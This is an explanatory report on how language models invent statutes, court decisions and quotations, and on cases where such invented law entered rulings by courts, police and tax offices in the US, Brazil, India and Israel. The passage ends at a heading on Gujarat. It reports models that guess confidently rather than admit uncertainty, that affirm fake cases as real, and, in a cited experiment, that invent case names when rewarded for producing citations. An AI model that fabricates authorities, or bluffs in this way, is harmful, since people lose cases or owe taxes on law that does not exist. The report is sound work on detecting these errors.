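# How law invented by AI enters the decisions of courts, police and government agencies

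## How legal authorities are checked and how a language model invents them

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce statutes, court decisions and quotations that do not exist. The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which the court sanctioned lawyers who had filed decisions made up by ChatGPT. Since then, judges, police forces and tax offices have also relied on made-up law in decisions that took effect. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of AI errors in court matters, including errors in judges' own orders, that had reached 2,203 entries by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

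A false citation in a lawyer's filing is only an argument, which the judge can reject. Once an official has relied on it in a decision, someone has lost a case or owes a tax partly because of a law that does not exist, and it is usually up to that person to get the decision undone. By then, several people have normally had a chance to look up the source.

### What a citation is for

A legal authority is a statute, regulation or earlier court decision cited to support a legal conclusion. Officials need authorities because they are not entitled to decide based on their own sense of fairness. A tax officer who imposes a penalty, for example, must point to the provision that allows it. In common-law countries such as the United States, England and India, a judge must also follow higher courts' earlier decisions on the same point.

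A citation shows where to find a legal authority. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of false citations in American court filings, breaks down the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the parties. "997 F.2d 762" means that the decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. A reporter is a series of volumes that prints courts' decisions. The cited passage is on page 767, and the brackets give the court, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, and the year. A note on what later happened to the case may follow.

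The parts of a case citation have to agree with one another. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the *U.S. Reports* print only Supreme Court decisions, while the *Federal Reporter* covers 13 appeals courts and the *Federal Supplement* covers 94 district courts. A reader can therefore tell that a citation to the *U.S. Reports* with an appeals court in the brackets is wrong without looking up the case. Citations to statutes are simpler, usually the name of the law and a section number.

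Few readers of a ruling look up its sources. They trust a citation partly because it is so exact. Anyone could look up page 767, so they assume somebody has. For a long time this was reasonable. A writer who could give the volume and page nearly always had the decision in hand or had copied the reference from someone who did, and making one up took deliberate dishonesty and put a career at risk. Liu and colleagues note that fabrications existed before language models but were rare. Ordinary slips were more common, and the researchers came across more than ten in federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and "216 F.3d 659" for 276 F.3d 659. A language model can easily produce a citation in the exact form without having any source, so the form is now much weaker evidence that the source exists.

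### The people who could catch a false one

The first person in the chain is the drafter, who may be a junior lawyer, an agency caseworker, or a law clerk who prepares a judge's rulings. Drafters normally find the authority, read it and write the citation, and they are the only people in the chain whose task requires them to open the source. If they copy a reference from an earlier document or a database summary, they assume that its author read the original.

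A supervisor then reviews the draft. The supervisor may be a partner in a law firm, a head of section or the judge who employs the clerk. Supervisors read for the argument and the result, and may look up an authority that surprises them. They assume the drafter has looked up the rest.

In a lawsuit, the opposing party has the strongest motive to check the authorities cited. A competent lawyer reads the decisions the other side relies on, mainly to find differences between those cases and the present one. The lawyer expects to argue about what a decision means but assumes it exists, because the colleague who cited it risks punishment for inventing one. People without a lawyer often cannot check the decisions because they have no subscription to a commercial legal database. When a police force or a tax office makes a decision, there may be no opponent to check its authorities beforehand, only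 a person who receives the decision afterwards.

The deciding official, or a clerk, normally reads the authorities that decide the outcome. The official tends to assume that a citation is sound if neither side has disputed it. Liu and colleagues write that when the people who file documents do not check them, the work passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges, whom American courts have repeatedly described as badly placed to do it. Establishing that a decision does not exist can take far longer than the minute it may take to confirm a real one, because each failed search leaves open the possibility that the decision is somewhere else. Fewer people check the citations when the official drafts the decision with a language model, or when a judge signs a ruling that one party's lawyer wrote.

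An appeal court sees the decision only if someone appeals, and then it generally considers the errors that the appellant raises. It asks whether the lower court applied the law correctly, assuming that the law is real. The last check comes at publication, when courts' own editors and commercial publishers prepare decisions for the reporters and link each citation to its source. An editor may notice a citation that has no source, but by then the decision already binds the parties. Publishers also assume that the court is responsible for its own reasons, and they never see most of what agencies decide.

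These assumptions are reasonable, since each person has limited time and good reason to think that someone else has checked the source. But if the drafter did not open it, later readers are relying on a check that nobody made.

### How a model produces a citation

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a number. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far. It draws one token from this distribution, which Dahl and colleagues write as Pr[xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁], adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process does not include looking anything up. Some systems first search a legal database and write from what they find, which engineers call retrieval, but a model without such a search has only what remains from its training.

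When a user asks a language model for a legal argument about a subpoena, the most likely text after the statement of a rule is a case name, because legal arguments contain citations. After the name comes a comma, then a volume number, the abbreviation of a reporter, a page, and the court and year in brackets. At each point some continuation is the most probable, whether or not the decision exists. Randomness is not the cause of the false citations. Most systems have a temperature setting, which controls how often the model departs from the most probable token. Dahl and colleagues generally kept it at zero, and the models they tested still gave false answers about cases.

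A language model can format a citation correctly and still get its content wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) distinguishes regular patterns from arbitrary facts. Spelling and closing brackets follow consistent rules, so errors in them disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday follows no rule, so training on other pets' birthdays does not help a model predict it. The layout of a citation is a regular pattern like spelling, but the volume and page where a case is printed are arbitrary facts that cannot be predicted from the parties' names.

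A model can still learn an arbitrary fact if its training text repeats the fact often enough, but only a few famous decisions are repeated that often, because courts cite very unevenly. *AutoLAW (2021)* examined 1.7 million American federal opinions and found that citations follow a power law, in which a few items receive a large share of the citations and the rest are spread across a great many others. The 5,000 most cited passages made up less than 0.5 percent of all cited passages but received 19 percent of the citations. Dahl and colleagues found that the models likewise did better on prominent cases than on obscure ones.

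A model can also know only part of a reference. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 100 references to computer-science papers and compared them with the real records. Fifteen were entirely correct and 17 matched no known paper. The other 68 pointed to real papers but had details wrong, although the instructions let the model leave uncertain fields empty. Titles and first authors needed the least repetition in the training data to come out right. Journals and numbers needed far more, and the model had hardly learned years of publication. It reproduced references nearly word for word only for papers with more than about 1,200 citations. The study tested one model on academic references, so the thresholds do not carry over to law. The order in which the model learns details probably matters more, since a case citation consists largely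 of numbers apart from the parties' names.

When a detail is missing, the model fills the gap with something that fits. One of Niimi's examples, a marketing article that does not exist, combined authors, part of a title and a journal from different real publications. Models can invent case names in the same way. In *Better Call Reward (2026)*, an experiment that rewarded a model for producing citations, the model produced "Bowers v. Hardy", a name close to that of the landmark decision *Bowers v. Hardwick*. All 12 case names in one test set passed an automatic check of their form, but only a search in a case database can show which of them are real.

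Developers train models to decline when they lack an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. A circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" is on by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch it off. This is correct for the basketball player Michael Jordan, because the model has information about him. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the same features can still suppress the refusal, and the model then gives a plausible but false answer. Anthropic did not test court cases, but a standard case name is familiar in the same way. According to OpenAI, the usual ways of training and grading models also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

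Liu and colleagues had several versions of ChatGPT write legal documents like those in which courts had found false citations. One citation, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", shows how convincing the result can look. The name is standard for disputes over orders to give evidence to a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges. F.2d is the right reporter for a federal appeals court, and the cited pages, 352–53, are a plausible distance from the opening page, 348.

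Page 348 of volume 995 exists, but the decision printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A ruling on the New York Courts website cites *Malcolm* as 995 F.2d 346, so it begins two pages before the page in the false citation. The ruling cites it for the factors that decide whether people exposed to asbestos should have their claims tried together. *Malcolm* has nothing to do with grand juries. The false citation does give the right court and year for *Malcolm*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1993. Someone who typed the number into a database and checked only whether a result came up would have found one.

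Language models also cite statutory provisions that do not exist. *NitiBench+ (2026)*, a test of 33 models on Thai law, counted 19,815 such citations. In 16,209 of them the model invented the law, and in the other 3,606 it cited a real law that had no such section. Two versions of Nemotron 3 Nano produced most of the invented laws, and the best models almost never made either error.

### Five kinds of error and two kinds of check

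An existence check means looking up whether the cited source exists under that name and number. A support check means reading the source to see whether it supports the point it is cited for. Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five kinds, and the two checks do not find the same kinds.

| Kind of error | Example from Liu and colleagues | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", in a Nevada filing; no such case exists | Existence |
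| Mismatched name | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.", with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Existence, if the reader compares name and number |
| Wrong page | Page 511 of a volume instead of page 514 | Support |
| False quotation | Words about courts' power "to police themselves", attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* but absent from the cited decision | Support |
| Misstated content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, which the decision does not discuss | Support |

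An invented authority is a source, quotation or paragraph that does not exist, while a misused authority is a real source cited for a point it does not support. An invented quotation attributed to a real decision passes a check that only confirms the decision exists.

A failed search also does not prove that a case was invented. Of 27,949 distinct citations in the older appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, 2,854 were missing from CourtListener, a large free database of American decisions. Most of the missing citations used a commercial service's own numbering. *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision from South Carolina, was not on CourtListener or Google Scholar, but a later federal ruling quotes it. In Canada, one free site covers all the courts, so an Ontario tribunal could describe the existence check as "a simple search on CanLII". American readers without a paid subscription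 have no equivalent.

Asking the model whether a case is real does not count as an existence check, because the models that Dahl and colleagues tested tended to answer yes about any case, including fake ones.

A support check takes longer and requires judgment, because a source can be genuine and on the right subject but still wrong for the facts. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks a model whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. The model says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A reader who checked only the cited paragraph would think the answer was correct. The same problem arises with a decision that a higher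 court has since overruled, or one from a court whose rulings do not bind the official.

People often cite a real authority for a proposition it does not support. This happened in 933 of the 2,203 matters (about 42 percent) on the tracker that Demir cites. Some of those matters may also contain invented authorities, so the figure does not show how many would have passed a check that every cited authority exists. The figure probably understates this misuse, because someone has to read the authority to notice it, whereas a search is enough to expose an invented one.

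## Invented precedents enter judges' rulings, 2023 to 2025

The plaintiff's brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited seven invented decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Elrod (2026) describes the *Varghese* citation in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a ruling on another lawyer's false citations. The reporter citation led to a different case, and the brief listed a real appeals judge, Patrick Higginbotham, among the judges who had supposedly decided *Varghese*. The lawyers kept defending the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. The court wrote in its June 2023 ruling that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. No court had relied on the seven invented decisions in a ruling.

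After *Mata*, invented law was thought to be a lawyers' problem that courts would catch. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but decided that the existing rules for lawyers were enough. The proposal did not cover what judges' own staff wrote. In 2025 the legal journalist Joe Patrice, quoted by the blogger Currier, wrote that thanks to opposing lawyers and diligent judges, "fake cases keep getting caught" before they do real harm. He thought a divorce case in Georgia was the first exception, but a Brazilian judge had issued a ruling with invented precedents in 2023.

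### A Brazilian ruling written by an adviser

Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the northern Brazilian state of Acre, issued a ruling that cited decisions the country's Superior Court of Justice had never made. AFP's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling* (2023) reports that Rodrigues told the National Justice Council, which oversees Brazil's courts, that a "trusted adviser" had written the text with help from AI. The tool was ChatGPT. Rodrigues called the result a "mere mistake" and blamed judges' workload. In November 2023 the council gave him 15 days to explain further and said it believed the case was the first of its kind in the country.

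The lawyer who lost the case realised that the precedents were fictitious and reported the ruling to the regional inspectorate of the federal courts, according to *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT* (Neri, 2023). The inspectorate's head then sent a warning to every federal judge and court employee in the region. *Circular Coger 33/2023* (Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região, 2023), dated 31 October 2023, does not name Rodrigues. It advises against searching for precedents with open AI tools that the judiciary's oversight bodies have not approved, and it reminds judges that they are responsible for what such tools contribute to their decisions.

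Brazilian judges already had that duty under a resolution that the National Justice Council adopted in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The resolution, which the circular cites, requires the competent authority always to examine a solution that AI proposes. A search would have been enough to catch the error, since the cited decisions did not exist. Rodrigues apparently assumed that the adviser had done this search, and the adviser relied on the tool. Neither the circular nor AFP gives the date of the ruling, so it is unclear how long it stood.

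### The Buckeye Trust order

The next case is easier to follow because the full text of the decision survives. Buckeye Trust, a family trust in Bengaluru, had received assets recorded at 6.69 billion rupees from its founder in 2018 and declared no income for that year. A tax officer accepted the return, but in March 2024 a more senior official set that assessment aside, reasoning that the assets should have been taxed as income. The trust appealed to India's Income Tax Appellate Tribunal, where two members heard the appeal and dismissed it on 30 December 2024.

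Partnership interests made up 99.7 percent of the assets by value. The trust argued that these interests were not "property" under the relevant section of the Income Tax Act, which covers "shares and securities" but does not mention partnerships. Writing for the tribunal in *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2*, Yadav (2024) answered that "share" can mean any part or portion of something. He cited three rulings from the Supreme Court and one from the Madras High Court, and concluded that they "clearly provide" that a partner's interest counts as a share.

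Singh (2025), in *Did Hallucinating AI Mess With a Tax Tribunal Order?*, reported that none of the four cited cases exists. Dhankar (2025), in *Phantom Precedents*, reported more exactly that two had invented names and citations, one had an invented name attached to another case's citation, and one led to a real case on an irrelevant point. Looking up each name together with its citation would therefore have exposed three of them, but someone would have had to read the fourth to see that it was irrelevant.

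The origin of the rulings is uncertain. A2Z Taxcorp's *ChatGPT hallucinations* cites two unnamed people close to the matter who said that ChatGPT had produced them, which is thin evidence. Dhankar leaves open whether the rulings reached the tribunal through one side's arguments or through the tribunal's own research.

Whoever supplied the invented precedents, nobody seems to have read the final order from beginning to end. A drafting note in the middle reads "this para will go at last", but nobody moved the paragraph. Elsewhere the text refers to a company as "name mentioned somewhere above". The paragraph numbers reach 13 and then go back to 11. Both members signed the order, but a second reader could hardly have missed all these errors, so they probably did not both read it through.

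The tribunal withdrew the order on 7 January 2025, eight days after issuing it. In the withdrawal, reproduced in the case note *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT*, the same two members wrote that they had found "certain inadvertent errors" when they looked at the order again. They did not say what the errors were or who had first noticed them. The accounting firm KPMG summarised the ruling for people planning family trusts, and its *Receipt of partnership interest without paying a consideration taxable as other income* presents the point about partnership interests as the tribunal's conclusion in a recent decision.

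The withdrawal also raised a legal difficulty. Dhankar points out that the section the tribunal invoked lets it correct a mistake apparent from the record, but that the Supreme Court has held that the section does not allow a rehearing on the merits. The trust was more immediately worried that the judicial member who had written the order intended to hear the case again. It went to the Karnataka High Court, which halted the rehearing. The case note *Buckeye Trust v. Registrar, ITAT* records that the tribunal's president then gave the case to a different bench, and that the High Court closed the matter in September 2025.

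The trust lost again in February 2026. Dubey (2026), in *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2*, held that the first tax officer had never enquired into the assets. He also held that the trust deed let the trustee add beneficiaries from outside the family, which ruled out an exemption for family trusts. Yadav had made both points in 2024, along with the one about partnership interests. The tribunal reached the same result without the four rulings, but the trust had waited 13 months for a new decision and needed a High Court case to get a different judge.

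### A divorce order in Georgia

The Georgia case that Patrice wrote about took longer to correct, although the invented cases were in the court's file before the judge ruled. Nimat Shahid's husband obtained a divorce in July 2022 after publishing a notice of the lawsuit, which courts allow when a person cannot find the other spouse. Shahid had moved to Texas. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not made a proper effort to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two decisions that do not exist.

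In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the Court of Appeals of Georgia that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. American trial judges often ask a party's lawyer to draft an order, called a proposed order, and sign it if they agree. Lynch had already cited the same two decisions in her filing opposing Shahid's request, and the appeal court could find none of the seven cases cited in that filing. The trial judge therefore had two chances to look up the decisions, first when Lynch cited them in her filing and again when they appeared in the order. Patrice attributed the failure to a busy or apathetic judge who signed one side's draft without checking it. Watkins made no finding about who, "or what", had put the cases there.

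Shahid pointed out the false citations when she asked for permission to appeal, and again in her brief. Lynch's reply did not mention them. It cited 15 cases, of which seven were invented and four were real but irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal.

Lynch also argued that the appeal court could not review the facts, because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. This argument often works because Georgia's appeal courts presume, without a transcript, that the trial judge followed the law. An order resting on invented cases could therefore have survived for lack of a transcript. Watkins held that the two non-existent cases were enough to rebut the presumption, since the defect was visible in the order itself.

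In *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, the Court of Appeals of Georgia vacated, or cancelled, the trial judge's order and sent the case back for a new hearing. It also ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a penalty of $2,500, the most the rules allowed. The court had accepted the appeal on 18 July 2024 and decided it on 30 June 2025, so the order stood for more than eleven months. In 2026, appeal courts again considered orders drafted by one side, in *Payne v. State* and other cases.

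### Two federal orders in July 2025

On the day of the Georgia decision, a federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion with errors that came from the judge's chambers, the office a judge shares with law clerks and sometimes student interns. Three weeks later, a federal judge in Mississippi did the same. No opposing lawyer had supplied the false material in either case.

The New Jersey case, *In re CorMedix*, was a securities lawsuit against a biopharmaceutical company. The defendants had filed a motion to dismiss, a request to end a lawsuit early because the complaint would not justify a claim even if it were true. Judge Julien Neals denied it on 30 June 2025. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers wrote to the judge about mistakes in the opinion. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later set them out in a letter to Neals:

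- The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. In one, CorMedix had supposedly "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".
- It put words into earlier court decisions that do not contain them.
- It reported that courts had denied motions to dismiss in cases where they had granted them.

These errors concerned the substance of the case. A securities claim of this kind depends on what the company told investors, so the first error amounted to invented evidence. The third error reversed the outcomes of the precedents. A case in which another court granted the motion, if anything, supports the defendants.

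Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, 23 days after issuing it. On 19 August he issued a new one, which again denied the motion. A footnote in the new opinion says that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", so Grassley was wrong to complain that it did not mention the withdrawn one. The footnote, as Neals quotes it, does not mention the false quotations or AI.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, which preserves the existing situation for a short time until the court can hear the dispute properly. The order stopped the state from enforcing a law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, as Mississippi Today's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025) reports. Grassley's (2025) letter to Wingate lists the errors. The order named plaintiffs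 and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the state law, made factual claims that the evidence did not support, and cited declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) by four people who do not appear anywhere in the case.

The state's lawyers raised the errors on 22 July, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* calls the new version "backdated". The state asked Wingate to restore the original to the public file and explain what had happened. He refused on 1 August, calling the mistakes "clerical" and writing that "[n]o further explanation is warranted".

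The same court treated lawyers differently. In September a magistrate judge, working on another case assigned to Wingate, required a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities got into the lawyer's brief. Grassley raised this contrast with Wingate in October and asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI, what review had taken place and what had caused each error.

### The judges' explanations

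Both judges replied through the office that administers the federal courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals's chambers and the intern's law school already prohibited this. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI web search tool that links to its sources, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", the court's public list of filings in a case.

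The Mississippi order was wrong about who the parties were and which declarations they had filed, both of which a docket shows. A tool that searches for its answers can evidently still produce people who are not in the documents, unless the clerk added them some other way, which the letter does not suggest. A Perplexity spokesperson told FedScoop that the company never claims perfect accuracy, that its tool had been "1.84% inaccurate" that day and that users should check its work (*Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*). An average like that is little guide to the risk in one court order, which can contain dozens of names, quotations and facts that must all be right.

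Wingate also explained that by "clerical" he meant the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information, not from errors in the legal reasoning or the result. Grassley objected to the word because lawyers normally use it for minor writing mistakes. Wingate's definition would cover almost any invented precedent that nobody had checked.

The judges gave the same answer to the main question. They said that draft opinions in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results law clerks verify, but that the published versions were early drafts that had skipped this review. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The identical wording makes the letters less useful as independent accounts of what happened.

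The evidence for this explanation is stronger in New Jersey than in Mississippi. By early August 2025, an unnamed person had told Reuters that a temporary assistant had used AI and that the opinion had gone out before review. Neals's August footnote also called the opinion a preliminary draft. Both accounts came before Grassley's inquiry. Wingate, by contrast, declined to explain the errors in August. In October, after Grassley had asked about them, he described the order as an unreviewed draft.

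Neither letter describes how an unfinished draft was filed as a court order, or whether the judge had read it first. The New Jersey court took 27 days after withdrawing its opinion to issue another. If a reviewed version had been ready on 30 June and someone had filed the wrong document, the court could have replaced it almost at once. More likely, nobody had yet done the review. The mistaken opinion stayed on the docket for more than three weeks without anyone in chambers noticing that it was a draft.

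### What the normal review would have caught

None of the errors on Grassley's lists is a citation to a nonexistent case, so a check that only establishes whether a cited source is real would have missed them all. Finding them required someone to open a document and compare it with the draft.

| Error | Order | What a reviewer had to open |
|---|---|---|
| Statements the defendants had not made | New Jersey | The complaint and the sources cited for the quotations |
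| Quotations missing from the cited decisions | New Jersey | The decisions |
| Wrong outcomes of earlier cases | New Jersey | The decisions, as far as the result |
| People who were not parties | Mississippi | The first page of the complaint |
| Declarations by four unknown people | Mississippi | The docket |
| Misquoted state law | Mississippi | The statute |
| Facts without support in the evidence | Mississippi | The evidence |

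A clerk who checked each quotation against its source would have found the false quotations from court decisions. Misstated outcomes are easier to miss, because a reader can confirm a quotation without reading how the case was decided. Citation-checking software checks references to legal sources, so it would probably have missed the statements attributed to the CorMedix defendants, which concerned the facts of the case. Someone had to compare those with the complaint. Neither judge mentions a separate step for checking facts against the parties' filings, although "several levels of review" may include one.

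The software would have helped least in Mississippi, because the listed errors, apart from the misquoted statute, concerned people and evidence. Anyone who knew the case should have been suspicious when they saw the wrong parties, so it is plausible that no careful reader saw the draft. The review would have depended on someone who knew the file, as the clerk who prepared the draft presumably did.

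The judges' explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Their normal procedure, if followed properly, would probably have stopped most of the errors. But it relied on later readers to find what the drafter had not checked, and those readers did not know that AI had produced part of the text. The intern in New Jersey had concealed this. A reviewer who expects a colleague's ordinary slips looks for a wrong page number or a misspelled name, and has little reason to check whether a quotation from a real decision actually appears in it. Elrod noted in February 2026 that false quotations and statements attributed to real cases had become a common form of the problem, and that wholly invented cases were easier to recognise.

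### New rules in the two chambers

Neals put the ban on AI in writing. It covers legal research and drafting by law clerks and interns. He had previously announced the ban orally, and the intern had broken both it and the law school's policy. Neals also strengthened the review of opinions but did not describe how. A written rule makes it harder to plead ignorance, but it does not help a reviewer notice a violation. The ban's limits are also hard to draw. Neals distinguishes between generating text with AI and using ordinary research tools that now have AI built in, such as the software that checks citations in his chambers.

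Wingate's letter does not mention a ban. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before the judge sees it, and staff must print all cited cases from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach them to the final draft. The printing rule is a simple and strong safeguard against invented cases, because nobody can print a decision that does not exist. It also lets the reader check quotations without searching for the text. In *Shahid*, it would have exposed both invented cases before the judge signed.

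It would have helped much less with Wingate's own order, because printed cases do not show who the parties are, whether four people filed declarations or what a state law contains. The second clerk is more useful for catching those errors, provided the clerk checks the draft against the file rather than only reading it for sense. Both of Wingate's rules apply whether or not the drafter admits to using AI, whereas Neals's ban works only if staff obey it.

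The measures the two judges adopted concern how staff write and review drafts, which suggests that the judges saw a weakness there as well as in filing. Neither describes a new control on filing, such as a requirement that the judge approve the exact document before it goes on the docket, though that is the obvious remedy if the problem was that staff published the wrong draft. The federal courts' interim guidance on AI, described in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' (2025) letter to Grassley, went out on 31 July 2025, after both judges had withdrawn their orders.

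Both judges removed the original orders from public view, saying they did not want anyone, particularly people without lawyers, to cite a faulty ruling in a later case. The risk is real, but a visible note on the original would also have addressed it, and removal makes it harder for outsiders to see what went wrong. The clerks' offices keep copies under the courts' record rules, but on the public docket the originals are available only as attachments to filings by the lawyers who complained.

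Those lawyers represented a company and a state government. In a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said he feared the truth might never have come out if the same thing had happened to a poor person or someone without a lawyer. An invented precedent may be even harder to detect than the errors in the federal cases. CorMedix could recognise a statement it had never made, and Mississippi knew who was suing it, but a person who loses because of an invented precedent must look up the case to discover that it does not exist.

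## Police and tax offices act on invented law, 2025 and 2026

Police forces and tax offices often make decisions before outsiders can check the law they cite. In one Israeli and four Indian cases from 2025 and 2026, the people affected or their lawyers discovered the false law. They found it before the judge ruled in the Israeli case, but only after the decision in the Indian cases, where the correction took five to eleven months.

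### A suspect's phone in Israel

In May 2025, Israeli media reported that police had cited non-existent law to keep a suspect's phone. Police were investigating the suspect, Ibrahim Mahajneh, for money laundering, embezzlement and tax fraud, according to a Times of Israel article quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Israel Police Recently Used [AI] to Prepare Arguments for a Criminal Case*, a post on an American legal blog.

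Ynetnews' *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case* reports that Mahajneh had agreed to let the police keep the phone until 2026. Two months later he asked for it back, saying that thieves had robbed his shop and he needed the phone to get into its security system. The police agreed, then changed their minds. His lawyer, Tamir Kalderon, asked the Hadera magistrates' court to release the phone, and the police opposed the request in a written response that cited two sections of law.

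At the hearing, Kalderon told Judge Ehud Kaplan that the sections did not exist and that he suspected ChatGPT had written the response. The police representative immediately admitted that the citations were wrong and withdrew the response, saying that whoever wrote it had made a mistake in good faith. In the remarks quoted by the press, the representative did not mention ChatGPT. The claim that ChatGPT was used is based on Kalderon's suspicion, which is plausible, though the headlines present it as fact.

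Kaplan wrote that he had been wrong to think he had seen everything in 30 years as a judge. One of the two laws appeared to be "a complete fabrication", and a Google search for its wording found nothing. He set the invented law aside and ruled that the police would keep Mahajneh's phone but copy his data, which he needed, onto an empty phone that he would give them.

Invented statutes are easier to expose than invented court decisions, because a reader can check whether the section is in the law's official text. Whoever wrote the police response evidently did not check, and the representative apparently had not checked before the hearing either. Kalderon could catch the error in time because the police had to give their legal reasons to a court, with a lawyer on the other side, before the judge decided.

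### KMG Wires and the faceless tax office

Indian taxpayers often have no such hearing. Under Section 144B of the country's Income Tax Act, taxpayers never meet the officer who examines their return and do not know who the officer is, so Indians call the system "faceless" assessment. A national centre assigns the file to an assessment unit, which may be in another part of the country, and passes messages between the unit and the taxpayer electronically. The government introduced the system partly to reduce opportunities for bribery and harassment.

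The system also removes the informal conversation in which a taxpayer's accountant might ask an officer about an unfamiliar ruling. So taxpayers depend more on the show-cause notice, a letter in which the office sets out a change it intends to make and asks the taxpayer for reasons not to. If the office leaves something out of the notice, the taxpayer may first learn of it from the final assessment.

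This happened to KMG Wires, which had declared a taxable income of 3.09 crore rupees for the assessment year 2023–24 (a crore is 10 million). On 27 March 2025 the tax office assessed its taxable income at 27.91 crore. The officer had added 22.66 crore for loans from the company's directors and 2.16 crore for purchases from a supplier, Dhanlaxmi Metal Industries, which together make up the whole increase of 24.82 crore. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the ruling in which the Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment on 6 October 2025.

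The three invented rulings concerned the loans. Section 68 of the Income Tax Act lets the tax office treat money in a company's books as income if the company cannot satisfactorily explain its source. When a lender pays money in and takes it out several times, adding up every deposit would count the same money more than once. The officer therefore used the peak balance, the highest amount outstanding during the year.

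The officer also included the opening balance, the amount already outstanding when the year began. If a company starts the year owing a director 10 crore and borrows another 3 crore, its peak balance is 13 crore, but only 3 crore arrived during that year. The officer cited three court decisions to justify including the earlier money, but none of them exists. KMG's lawyer, Dharan Gandhi, told the court that several High Courts, including Bombay's own, had held that the opening balance cannot be added under Section 68. If Gandhi was right, the invented decisions stated the opposite of the real law on the point that produced most of the increase.

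The error over the purchases was simpler. The tax office wrote to Dhanlaxmi on 4 March 2025 and asked for details by the next day. Dhanlaxmi replied on 8 March, confirming the sales and enclosing about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. The officer issued the assessment 19 days later, but it stated that the supplier had not replied. The department apologised for overlooking the reply, though its lawyer told the court that inspectors had also visited Dhanlaxmi's address and found no such business there. A guard had told them that someone had extracted copper on the site about a year and a half earlier.

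A language model may have produced the invented rulings, but the office could have missed 100 pages in its own file without one. The officer seems to have read neither the cited sources nor the evidence carefully. The judges, B. P. Colabawalla and Amit Jamsandekar, clearly suspected AI. They wrote that people tend to rely heavily on its results and that an official deciding a case must cross-check them. But they did not identify a tool and left it to the tax office to show where the rulings had come from.

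The tax office could have found the error by searching for the three decisions. Section 144B also provides for review units, whose tasks include checking whether a draft assessment deals properly with the relevant court decisions, but the ruling does not mention any review of KMG's assessment. KMG had the most reason to look up the decisions, but the office never sent it a show-cause notice about the peak balance or showed it the calculation. The company therefore saw the decisions only after the office had used them to increase its assessed income.

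On 22 September 2025 the local tax officer issued an order correcting the references to the missing decisions, but the department still argued that the addition was right. It also asked the High Court to leave the dispute to the ordinary tax appeal, which KMG had already filed to meet the deadline. The court refused and cancelled the assessment, the tax demand and a notice proposing a penalty, because the office had not given the company a fair chance to respond. It did not decide whether either addition was correct.

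The High Court ordered the officer to start again with a proper notice and a hearing, and to finish by 31 December 2025. The officer also had to give KMG at least seven days' notice of any decisions the new assessment would rely on. This is a good remedy for the weakness in the faceless procedure, because the taxpayer can check that the cited decisions exist and support the officer's position before the assessment is made. But the order applied only to KMG's reassessment, and such notice would be less useful to a taxpayer without a lawyer or accountant.

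### Tax and customs orders in Gujarat

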